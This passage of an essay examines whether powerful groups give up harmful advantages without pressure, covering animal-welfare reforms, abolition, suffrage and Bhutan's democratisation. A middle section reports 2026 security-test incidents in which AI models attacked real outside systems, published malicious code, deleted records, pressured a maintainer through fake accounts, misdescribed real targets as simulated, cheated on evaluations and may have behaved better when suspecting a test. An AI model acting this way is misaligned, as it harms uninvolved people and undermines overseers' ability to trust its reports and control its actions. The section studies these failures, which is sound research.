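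The size of the price rise in California is disputed. SAN's *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* reports that the National Pork Producers Council, an industry lobby, cites a study that found rises of nearly 20% for the products covered. Critics call that overstated. Farmers in other states also had to pay for new animal housing or lose Californian customers, though they had no vote on the law. An earlier Californian cage law, in force from 2015, hurt the state's own farmers. Ferguson cites research by Mullally and Lusk, who found that it cut the number of laying hens in California by about 35%, while eggs from other states filled the gap.

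Unlike pigs, the pork industry could fight back in court and in Congress. It lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four in 2023, then asked Congress to stop states from setting standards for animals raised elsewhere. The House passed such a measure in April 2026 by 224 votes to 200, as part of a farm bill. The Senate's agriculture committee left it out, and Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* reports that the attempt has now failed.

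In September 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a bolder proposal, which would have ended factory farming within 25 years and applied the same standards to imported food. Almost exactly the same share had voted yes in California. Switzerland had banned battery cages in 1992, twenty years before the EU, so its voters were hardly indifferent to animals. The Swiss government had warned of higher food prices and conflicts with trade agreements, and the measure would have affected far more of what people eat than California's did. The two results fit the idea that voters will accept a small cost for animals but not a large one, though two votes in different countries can't establish that.

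Voters also support reforms that they do not pay for as shoppers. In an American survey, Caputo et al. (2023) found that the largest group of consumers, 55%, chose eggs mainly by price and did not distinguish between caged and cage-free. Part of the reason may be that one vote almost never decides a referendum, so voting yes barely changes what a voter can expect to pay for eggs. A more generous explanation is that a shopper who pays extra alone helps very few hens, while a law makes everybody contribute. On either explanation, a yes vote is weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice than paying the same extra amount in a shop.

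### Fur farming

Bans on fur farming go further than cage reform because they end a whole practice. More than a dozen European countries have passed one. Most supporters gave up little, since few Europeans buy fur and the bans generally leave shops free to import it. When Parliament banned fur farming in England and Wales in 2000, only about a dozen mink farms were left, and the government compensated their owners.

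The Netherlands is a better test because it had a large mink industry. Its parliament passed a ban that would take effect in 2024, giving farmers over a decade to recover their investments. In 2020 the coronavirus spread through the mink farms, making the animals a danger to people, and the government closed the farms early, with compensation. But the decision to end the industry came years before the virus.

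Denmark, the world's largest producer of mink skins, had made no such decision. In November 2020 it ordered the killing of all its mink, about 15 million, because it feared that they would spread a new coronavirus variant. This fear emptied Danish farms much faster than persuasion had emptied Dutch ones, but Denmark had not renounced mink farming, and farmers were allowed to start again in 2023.

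### How campaigners put pressure on companies

Many changes in egg farming came through companies that buy eggs. Campaigners usually choose a company with a well-known brand and privately ask it to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it refuses, they attack its reputation with protests, advertisements and footage from farms. They stop when it publishes a pledge with a deadline, and then use the pledge to press its competitors.

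Campaigners target restaurants and supermarkets because these companies have less to lose by agreeing than egg farmers do. Suppose a restaurant chain has sales of £500 million a year and spends £2 million of that on eggs. If cage-free eggs cost 20% more, switching costs it £400,000 a year. A campaign that drove away one customer in 200 would cost it £2.5 million in sales, and therefore £500,000 in profit if it makes 20p on each pound of those sales. Because that is more than the cost of switching, the chain should give in even if nobody on its board cares about hens. An egg farmer has no famous brand to protect and would have to rebuild the sheds.

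The chain's customers pay slightly higher prices, and its suppliers pay to convert their farms. The campaigners give time and donations, but most of them lose no income from eggs.

After a company makes a pledge, campaigners check whether it follows through. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups, publishes a yearly report that sorts companies into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs". The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* openly presents this sorting as a risk to the reputation of companies that fall behind. Ordinary shoppers are poor at enforcing pledges because they can't punish a store for breaking one they have never heard of. In the survey by Caputo et al., only 19% believed that their grocery store had made a cage-free pledge.

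### Do companies keep their pledges?

Companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due by 2024, up from 89% a year earlier, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. The figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, which has an interest in showing that its campaigns work. It counts a small café chain the same as a large supermarket chain, so it doesn't show what share of the hens covered by the pledges left their cages. It also leaves out pledges that were not yet due. Companies had made nearly 2,600 pledges by May 2024, but only 1,199 companies had fulfilled theirs, according to The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024).

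Some companies also report meeting their pledges before all the eggs they use are cage-free. Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, announced in 2026 that it had reached 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. But physical cage-free eggs made up only 62% of its supply in Asia, according to the Open Wing Alliance (2026), and the company also used egg credits, which pay for cage-free production elsewhere.

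British supermarkets pledged in 2016 to stop selling boxed eggs from caged hens by the end of 2025. The caged share of retail eggs fell from 41% in 2016 to 21% in 2024, according to *Ban the keeping of laying hens, pullets and breeder layers in cages* (2026) from Defra, the British farming ministry. Defra thinks pledges alone will not end the use of cages, because most don't cover eggs used as ingredients or young hens that have not begun to lay. It has proposed banning the remaining cages by 2032.

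A fair test of follow-up would compare similar pledges that campaigners did and did not chase. The 92% figure can't provide that comparison because the coalition that counts the pledges also chases them. Governments' compliance with the battery cage ban offers a rough before-and-after comparison. When the ban took effect in January 2012, the Commission sent warning letters to 13 countries that had failed to comply despite twelve years' notice. By the following year only Greece and Italy were still breaking the rules, according to Farmers Weekly's *Greece and Italy face charges on hen welfare*, and the Commission took both to court. Some of the other eleven would probably have complied late anyway. Still, the Commission's own promise of a wider ban, which nobody could enforce at first, lapsed until campaigners went to court and protested.

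The effects of pledges are also hard to separate from those of laws. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from 10% to 48% in about a decade, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), but eleven states also passed laws against caged eggs. For the same reason, Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that a rise in pledges does not prove that campaigns caused it.

### Does no resistance mean no renunciation?

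Farmed animals have gained some protections even though they cannot organise or bargain. The Dutch gave up mink farming, and Californians voted for pig welfare rules that make pork more expensive. If the pressure account were right, these animals should have gained nothing. Resistance by the affected parties is therefore not necessary.

The pressure account explains these cases better if it includes pressure from third parties. Most of the companies and farmers gave way to campaigners, voters or the law, as British planters had. But the campaigns would not have existed unless some people had cared about the animals without being forced to. Conscience seems to have started these reforms, and pressure spread them to people who did not share that concern.

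The reforms are also small compared with what people still take from animals. Most change how animals live but not whether they are killed. Ending all remaining cage use in the EU would help about 135 million hens, while the number of land animals slaughtered worldwide rose by about 1.6 billion in 2024. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because the increase was largely in chickens raised for meat rather than laying hens.

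Much of that growth comes from larger and richer populations, and from people eating chicken where they might have eaten beef, so it does not mean people have become more callous. It takes well over a hundred chickens to replace the meat of one cow. In Europe the number of cattle slaughtered is falling.

Animals' lack of resistance does not by itself explain why the reforms are so small. Billions of people value meat highly, and most of them do not think that killing animals for food is wrong. Enslaved people did resist, and they too waited centuries while slavery was profitable and few outsiders objected. But animals clearly have no way to correct their own advocates. Defra notes that hens in barns and free-range systems can suffer more disease, broken bones and pecking than caged hens, at least while farmers are learning to manage them, and hens can't tell anyone which system they would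 prefer. Defra's estimate of the effects of its proposed ban assigns all £375 million of the benefits to households, so the hens' welfare seems to count only through what people would pay for it.

### Infants and severely disabled people

Infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities cannot organise or bargain either, but almost every country forbids killing them or farming them for profit. An inability to bargain therefore can't fully explain how people treat animals.

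Kinship is an obvious part of the explanation. Every voter was once an infant, most become parents, and anyone may have a disabled child. Relatives can also act for people who cannot act for themselves. In Pennsylvania, where schools could turn away children with intellectual disabilities, a parents' association sued the state and by 1972 had won the children access to public education. Farmed animals have no relatives who can take legal action on their behalf.

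But kinship has often failed to protect people when harming them was profitable or a government saw them as a burden. British textile mills employed very young children, whose parents often needed the wages, and Parliament did not bar most mills from hiring children under nine until 1833. Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill patients in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941. Complaints from relatives and a sermon by the Catholic bishop Clemens August von Galen helped persuade Hitler to halt the gassings in August 1941, but doctors and nurses kept killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war.

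Sympathy can also protect those who are not kin. Many countries would prosecute an owner who kept a dog the way farmers legally keep a sow, though there is little reason to think a sow suffers less. People live with dogs and rarely meet pigs, and in those countries hardly anyone earns a living from dog meat. South Korea did have a dog-meat industry, but by the time its parliament voted in January 2024 to ban the trade from 2027, dogs had become common pets and few Koreans still ate them.

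## AI models that harmed outsiders during security tests in 2026

In all the cases so far, people decided whether to give up a harmful advantage. In the summer of 2026, several AI models attacked real people and companies during security tests. The investigations that followed provide early evidence on the *self-restraint of an AI system*, meaning that its own dispositions keep it from using an advantage over people when nothing outside it would stop or punish it. The tests came fairly close to this condition because the testers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

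### What the models did

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), published by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes four incidents in which models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.

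In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site where programmers download code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that check new software for threats. One firm's system exposed its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into several outside systems after its assigned target shut down, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to abandon its task.

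The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported a separate incident from July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the programmer in charge, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The nine runs are therefore not all independent failures.

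According to Cyber Daily, AISI had set the exercise up wrongly, with no apparent solution, and said this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

### What the investigators concluded about motive

Anthropic first treated its own incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that they were reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish the task. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise.

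The best evidence of bias comes from an experiment in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the task. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the original model had clearly identified them as real only 1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the systems were real, while the original model sometimes didn't address the question. But 72% of the time, the original model did address it and wrongly described the results as simulated.

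Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion for AISI. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of them for the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17% it argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, which turns a good reason not to attack into an excuse for attacking.

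Niebuhr thought privileged groups deceive themselves in much this way. Whether a model deceives itself is less clear, because its written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Anthropic's tools for interpreting internal activity found signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had called it simulated. Those tools can produce false explanations, so Anthropic treats the result as a weak hint. AISI's researchers think the bias probably served the assigned task, but they lacked the details of the model's training needed to confirm this.

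### Would better information have stopped the attack?

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays in which researchers edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with such a summary to make room to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misdescribed real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the people were outside the exercise and that the attack would have real consequences for them.

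The researchers ran 25 replays with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 per model. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to the model's actions, so the replays put nobody at risk. Separately, they paused the model at the same point and asked it about the attack.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every replay. When the researchers added a section ordering the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

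The order therefore did most of what the facts had failed to do. This is discouraging, because self-restraint has to work without an order. Models that stopped attacking also typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

Anthropic had more success when it put the information in the latest result instead. When it added a line there stating flatly that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Weaker signs that the system was real changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did.

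The position of a warning may explain part of the difference between the two sets of experiments. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic's reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing in its record, but only 40% of the time when three steps of its own work followed the reminder. AISI's clarifications were in the middle of a long summary, alongside a plan for continuing the attack.

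### The gap between answers and actions

Mythos 5's answers in the later replays suggested that it would leave the maintainer alone. Asking a model what it thinks is one of the easiest ways to learn about its values, but in this case the answers were a poor guide to how it behaved.

Six of the seven models that AISI compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all from Anthropic.

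Anthropic asked its research model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did. This does not strictly contradict its answers, which applied only if the target was certainly real. But such a commitment offers little protection when the model that made it also decides whether the condition is met.

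One explanation for the gap is that the question itself brings up the possibility of harm. When models attacked in AISI's replays, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of cases, depending on the model. They may often not have considered a question they could have answered correctly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

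Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because models in an earlier AISI study of cheating in security exercises sometimes considered whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). Similarly, many eighteenth-century Britons were horrified by the slave trade but carried on as before. It makes little difference to the person harmed whether the attacker forgot about the harm or considered it and continued.

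### Why newer models attacked less

The replays began in the middle of an attack, so they tested whether a model would stop. AISI also built 100 simulated exercises to test whether models would start an attack after earlier attempts to find the flag had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

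| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
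| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate is not enough to show restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it ran into obstacles that a more capable model with the same dispositions might overcome. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 are more promising, since they attacked far less and usually gave the right reason for not attacking.

Better training could explain this. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that more training on good conduct reduced such reasoning in a test it had kept out of training.

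But the newer Claude models also wrote that the exercise might be a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. If the newer models held back because they suspected a test, they might behave worse when they don't suspect one. Their good behaviour would then resemble a response to outside pressure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about why the newer models held back. AISI is more cautious in its own report, where it concludes that it cannot confidently credit better training.

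Both explanations could be partly right, but suspecting a test can also make a model more willing to cause harm. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A model that correctly identifies its target as fake has less reason to hold back. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack a real person.

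Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentioned a test with runs in which the same model did not. This would not settle the question, because a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

### A task is not a privilege

People had assigned these models a target to attack, and the models had no estate or income to protect, unlike a planter who kept slaves for his own profit. The models were more like an employee who harms strangers to finish a job. The tests are therefore better evidence of how a model pursues a goal than of whether it would give up a position of power.

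The tests were run without some safeguards, so they are a poor guide to everyday risk. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But filters are an outside control, so leaving them on would have made the tests less informative about whether the models restrain themselves.

It is also unclear how rare such conduct is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as its four. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack an outsider, so they are weak evidence of how often models pass up such an opportunity.

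### Tests in which models held back

The best examples of restraint that hurt a model's chances of completing its task come from AISI's 100 exercises. In one run, Opus 5 wrote that attacking an outside project was "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". Earlier attempts had already failed, so giving up this route could mean failing the exercise. Here too, it is unclear whether the model suspected a test.

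One research model stopped when it recognised a real company, giving up a possible route to the flag. This was not a staged test. However, when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and a model that has rationalised continuing might never stop.

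In AISI's cheating study, five models each broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of their 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models were not caught cheating in the large majority of runs, but most of the exercises had a legitimate solution, so following the rules may not have required them to give up anything. Another UK AISI evaluation detected no model sabotaging safety research on its own initiative. This is reassuring about sabotage but is weak evidence of restraint, since sabotage would presumably not have helped with the task.

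Permission to stop made a large difference. Anthropic replayed the research model's incident with a new instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking the environment was broken. The model quit every time within four turns of its target shutting down. When the replay started later, with the model already considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Because the instruction removed most of the disadvantage of stopping, these results are weaker evidence of restraint than if the model had refused at the risk of failing. They suggest that some of the harm came from giving a model a task it could not finish and no acceptable way to give up.

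## What the cases share and what wider comparisons show

Seven historical cases are too few to prove a general rule, but comparing them shows which explanations fit most of them. The times in the table run from an early organised demand to the main reform.

| Case | What the advantage was worth | Who pressed, and how | Who decided | Who received compensation | How long it took | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
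| Quaker slaveholding | A slave's labour or sale price | Fellow Quakers, with visits and then threats of expulsion | The Yearly Meeting, then each owner | Nobody, though a few owners paid the people they freed | 88 years from the first protest | Yes |
| British slave trade | Ending it cost Britain up to 1.8% of national income a year | Petitioners, and later voters | Parliament | Nobody in 1807 | 24 years from the Quaker petition of 1783 | Yes |
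| British Caribbean slavery | Owners received 5% of national income for giving it up | British campaigners and Jamaican rebels | Parliament | Owners, in cash and unpaid labour | 10 years from the 1823 campaign, and 5 more to full freedom | Yes |
| British vote, 1832 | Control of the Commons by at most 3% of the English population | Petitioners, rioters and Whig politicians | Parliament, with the Lords last to give way | Nobody | 19 months from Grey's taking office, after decades of proposals | Yes |
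| Swiss men's vote | About half the weight of each man's vote | Women's groups, with petitions and marches | Male voters | Nobody | 53 years from the general strike of 1918 | Yes |
| White rule in South Africa | Exclusive power, most of the land and cheap labour | Strikers, township protesters, foreign lenders and governments | The government, after white voters backed talks | Officials kept pensions and owners kept property | 82 years from the founding of the ANC in 1912 | Yes |
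| Farmed animals | Cages save a European who eats 200 eggs a year about 60 cents, but meat is worth far more | Human campaigners | Governments, voters and companies | Some fur farmers | 13 years from the EU's battery cage law to the ban, with most uses continuing | The battery cage ban has |

Somebody asked for each of these reforms, but the cases differ in whether those who suffered could fight back. Enslaved Jamaicans and black South Africans could make the old system very expensive to maintain, and without their resistance it would probably have lasted longer. People enslaved by Philadelphia Quakers, Swiss women and farmed animals posed no such threat but still gained something, which is hard to reconcile with the view that powerful groups give up harmful advantages only under pressure.

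The people who made the decision often had little to lose. Most MPs owned no slaves, and most Californians who voted to give hens more space keep no hens. Swiss men and white South Africans did vote on their own advantage. Swiss men faced a small loss and no threat, while white South Africans faced a very large loss and gave way only under heavy pressure. Conscience may be enough when the loss is small, but more pressure may be needed as the loss grows. The Quakers also fit this pattern, since many slave owners among them ignored moral appeals until they faced expulsion.

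How much a group stood to lose does not explain how long reform took, though. Swiss men took 53 years to give women the vote, although they had little to lose, while Parliament voted to free the slaves ten years after campaigners turned against slavery itself. Compensation is easier to explain, since it mostly went to people who could obstruct the reform, such as planters and South African officials, and hardly ever to those who had suffered.

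### Threats and reform in many countries

Studies of many countries can include the places and years in which nothing changed. Aidt and Jensen followed European countries from 1820 to 1938 to see whether fear of revolution led governments to give more men the vote. Nobody recorded how frightened governments were, so Aidt and Jensen counted revolutions in other countries, since news of these could encourage rebels at home and alarm rulers. They listed 42 events in which rival armed groups with substantial popular support controlled parts of a state for at least a month, and used the 16 largest in their main analysis.

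On 21 March 1848, after watching damaging clashes in Vienna and Berlin, the Danish king offered a liberal constitution to the crowds outside his palace. Aidt, Leon and colleagues quote the political scientist Kurt Weyland's account of this in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

One more revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform. If a country had a 5% chance of reform in an ordinary year, those higher odds would raise it to about 8%. The link was stronger between countries that were close together or had related languages.

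Aidt and Jensen adjusted for income, education, war, inequality and other possible causes. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain away their main result. But news from abroad can persuade as well as frighten. A Dutch minister who read about Paris in 1848 may have been frightened, or may have come to think that the French had good reasons to revolt.

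Fear can also lead to repression. In Aidt and Jensen's model, a ruling group that expects a revolt compares the cost of putting it down, *r*, with the cost of sharing power. Suppose that sharing power costs the group *s* every year, and that it counts each year's loss as a fraction *β* of the same loss a year earlier. The total cost of sharing power is then *s*/(1 − *β*), and the group prefers reform to repression only when

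*r* > *s*/(1 − *β*).

If *s* is 3 and *β* is 0.9, the group loses 30 in total by sharing power. It will send in troops if it would lose 20 by using them, but extend the vote if it would lose 40 by using them, so the same threat can lead to either outcome.

Studies of riots within a country face another problem, because an unpopular government can cause both riots and reform. In a 2016 study that Aidt and colleagues summarise, Toke Aidt and Gabriel Leon tried to avoid this problem by using droughts in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. A drought lowers incomes and drives people into crowded cities, which makes riots more likely. Aidt and Leon estimate that riots caused by drought raise the chance of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.

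That estimate assumes that drought affects democracy only through riots. A drought could also help bring about reform without a riot by reducing a government's revenue, discrediting it if it mishandles food shortages, or making it more dependent on foreign donors who want elections.

The economist Roger Congleton, whom Aidt and colleagues quote, doubts that revolt explains Europe's liberal reforms. He points out that governments passed them under existing constitutional rules, that every country passed at least some reforms without a large revolt beforehand, and that many large demonstrations produced no obvious result. Threats were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reform, but they could still have made it more likely.

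### How often rulers chose democracy

Even when unrest comes before a reform, the ruler may not have meant to concede anything. In *Democracy by mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined 270 moves towards democracy between 1800 and 2015. Scholars disagree about what counts as such a move, so he used eight definitions and averaged the results. Rulers chose democracy deliberately in 23% of cases and lost power without having made a clear mistake in 3%. In the other 74%, at least one mistake by the ruler or the ruling group helped to bring democracy about.

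Augusto Pinochet held a plebiscite in Chile that he was sure he would win, and lost. Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands because he thought Britain would not fight. Treisman counts a choice as a mistake if another available option would have served the ruler better, even if the choice looked sensible at the time.

Mass unrest preceded 75–84% of the cases Treisman studied, depending on the definition. But the full commitment model, in which an elite shares power because nobody would believe its promises otherwise, fitted only 4–6%. South Africa in 1994 was the only case Treisman rated a very probable fit. Treisman also cites David Art, who found strong evidence of fear of revolution behind only two of 16 early Western democratisations.

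These results count against both accounts, though less than they seem to, because a ruler can make a mistake and still fall to pressure. In Bangladesh in 1990, the shooting of several students and a professor was a mistake because it set off nationwide protests, but the protesters forced President Ershad out.

Some of the mistakes also involved another person's choice. In 7–12% of cases, the ruler or ruling group gave power to somebody who turned out to favour democracy or to be bad at resisting it. General Franco mistakenly expected Juan Carlos to preserve Spain's dictatorship. Juan Carlos chose to help end it, and he also thought the monarchy needed modern institutions to survive.

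The main limitation is that Treisman studied only successful cases. Autocrats who stay in power also make mistakes, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how much mistakes raise the chance of democracy. The classification also depends heavily on one scholar's judgement, although a research assistant who independently checked 14 cases agreed about all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes.

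### Pressure without weapons

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people and make soldiers, officials and business leaders more willing to desert the government. If so, pressure works partly by changing the minds of people who had supported the government.

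Later researchers have challenged the contrast between violent and nonviolent campaigns. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) studied 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots by unarmed civilians were associated with political liberalisation. Many campaigns that scholars call nonviolent included such riots. People may also be more likely to take up arms against the harshest governments, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth has since reported that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s, though violent ones did much worse.

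### Do values change before or after reform?

In *What helped the voiceless?* (2020), Mauricio Baker tries to combine pressure and values in one model. The study appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. It draws mainly on the histories of abolition and voting rights, with shorter studies of climate policy and the regulation of genetic engineering.

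In the model, one group decides whether to give another group legal protection or political representation. Three things make it more likely to refuse:

- it profits from exploiting the other group
- including the other group would be expensive, for example because of higher taxes
- its members have values that favour exclusion

Four things make it more likely to agree:

- the excluded group can resist effectively
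- the excluded group would be a useful ally
- other countries press for the change
- its own members have inclusive values

Future generations cannot resist or offer an alliance, so in this model they depend mostly on other people's values. Baker therefore doubts that the moral progress of the past two centuries will extend to them automatically.

Baker also suggests that changes in values often followed a reform instead of causing it. Newly included people can argue for their own equality, and children grow up thinking of the new rules as normal. Businesses that depended on the old system disappear, so fewer people have a reason to defend it. Baker admits this part is speculative.

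The historical cases give mixed support to the idea that people's values change after they experience a reform. Experience of local women's suffrage did seem to make Swiss men more willing to accept it nationally. But among the Quakers and in Britain, many people's values changed long before the reform, although this change was not enough on its own to bring the reform about.

A more serious weakness is that Baker built the model partly from the same cases that are supposed to support it. The factors have no weights, so the model can explain almost any outcome after the fact. The model allows only two groups in each country, so it puts British petitioners in the same group as the slaveholders they opposed. Baker, who is not a professional historian, left out Brazil for lack of time to find good sources, although more enslaved Africans were taken there than anywhere else. When a reader asked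 how five more case studies might affect the conclusions, Baker guessed that there was a 30% chance that any given conclusion would change.

Buchanan (2025) argues in the *Introduction* to *Ideology and Revolution* that resistance produces new moral concepts, because people who resist need to explain what is wrong. For example, they added more specific complaints, such as "exploitation", to broad ones about "tyranny". Protesters in eighteenth-century France demanded cheaper bread and probably had no general theory of how a society should share its wealth. Over the next two centuries, growing concern about material inequality helped produce the idea that the state has a duty to limit it and to support the unemployed.

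Resistance can therefore produce an argument that later persuades people whom the resisters could never have threatened. But Buchanan warns that the struggle sometimes strengthens the existing order.

His theory is hard to test, because almost every reform followed some resistance. He claims only that struggle is one important cause of social change, alongside others such as war and technology. He also recognises that people sometimes resist on behalf of others, as abolitionists and animal advocates do. Animals cannot make moral arguments, so in their case the new ideas must come entirely from people who are not suffering the harm.

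### A king who introduced elections

Bhutan offers the best evidence that a ruler can give up power without a demand from the people who gain it. According to Kaul, a scholar of Bhutanese politics, King Jigme Singye Wangchuck handed executive power to a council of ministers in 1998 and started the drafting of a constitution in 2001. In 2005 he stunned the country by announcing a transition to parliamentary democracy. International IDEA's *Bhutan* reports that he abdicated in favour of his son in 2006 and that the first parliamentary elections followed in 2008.

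Few of the Bhutanese king's subjects seem to have wanted democracy. *Bhutan's democratic doubts*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported widespread apprehension when officials held practice elections in 2007. According to The Globalist, no foreign power was pressing for democracy, and neither the elite nor the farmers who made up most of the population were calling for an end to royal rule. The king even told former members of his government to form the parties that would compete.

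*When Agency Triumphs Over Structure* (Gallenkamp, 2012) concludes that the king alone began and directed Bhutan's transition to democracy, contrary to the usual view that democracy never arrives without a struggle. *Democratization by decree* (Turner, Chuki and Tshering) also finds most standard explanations unconvincing for Bhutan. The monarchy had already made reforms from above. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, traces the process back to legal reforms in the 1950s that abolished slavery and created a national assembly.

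But some people in Bhutan had asked for political rights. In 1990 members of the Nepali-speaking minority held demonstrations in the south. The same king's government answered with arrests and expulsions, and around 100,000 people ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. By the time he announced elections, many of the people with the strongest grievances were outside the country and could not vote, and most of the subjects who gained power had not asked for it.

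It is also unclear how much power Bhutan's monarchy lost. The *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (Treisman, 2020) lists a move towards democracy in Bhutan under only five of the eight definitions. Corbett, Veenendaal and Ugyel, in *Why Monarchy Persists in Small States*, classify Bhutan as a country where the king can still exert considerable political influence. They argue that monarchs in very small states are often personally popular and can be fairly confident that most of their subjects will not demand more radical change, which makes sharing power safer.

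But popularity does not make monarchs want to share power. In Liechtenstein, Prince Hans-Adam II used public disappointment with elected politicians to increase his power. In Tonga, the old king ignored or blocked demands for democracy until he died in 2006, and his successor introduced reforms. These differences suggest that a ruler's own values can matter a great deal when nobody can force the decision. Self-interest may still have influenced Bhutan's king, who could see a Maoist revolt threatening the monarchy in neighbouring Nepal.

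Bhutan still counts against the view that powerful groups give up advantages only under pressure, because nobody was making royal rule hard to maintain in 2005. It is much weaker evidence that powerful groups will give up advantages for people they fear or dislike.

### The cases that go missing

Studying only successful reforms can make revolts look much more effective than they are. Suppose that 100 places have a revolt and 20 of them reform, while another 100 places have no revolt and 5 of them reform. A historian who studies only the 25 reforms will find that a revolt came before 80% of them, even though only 20% of the revolts were followed by reform.

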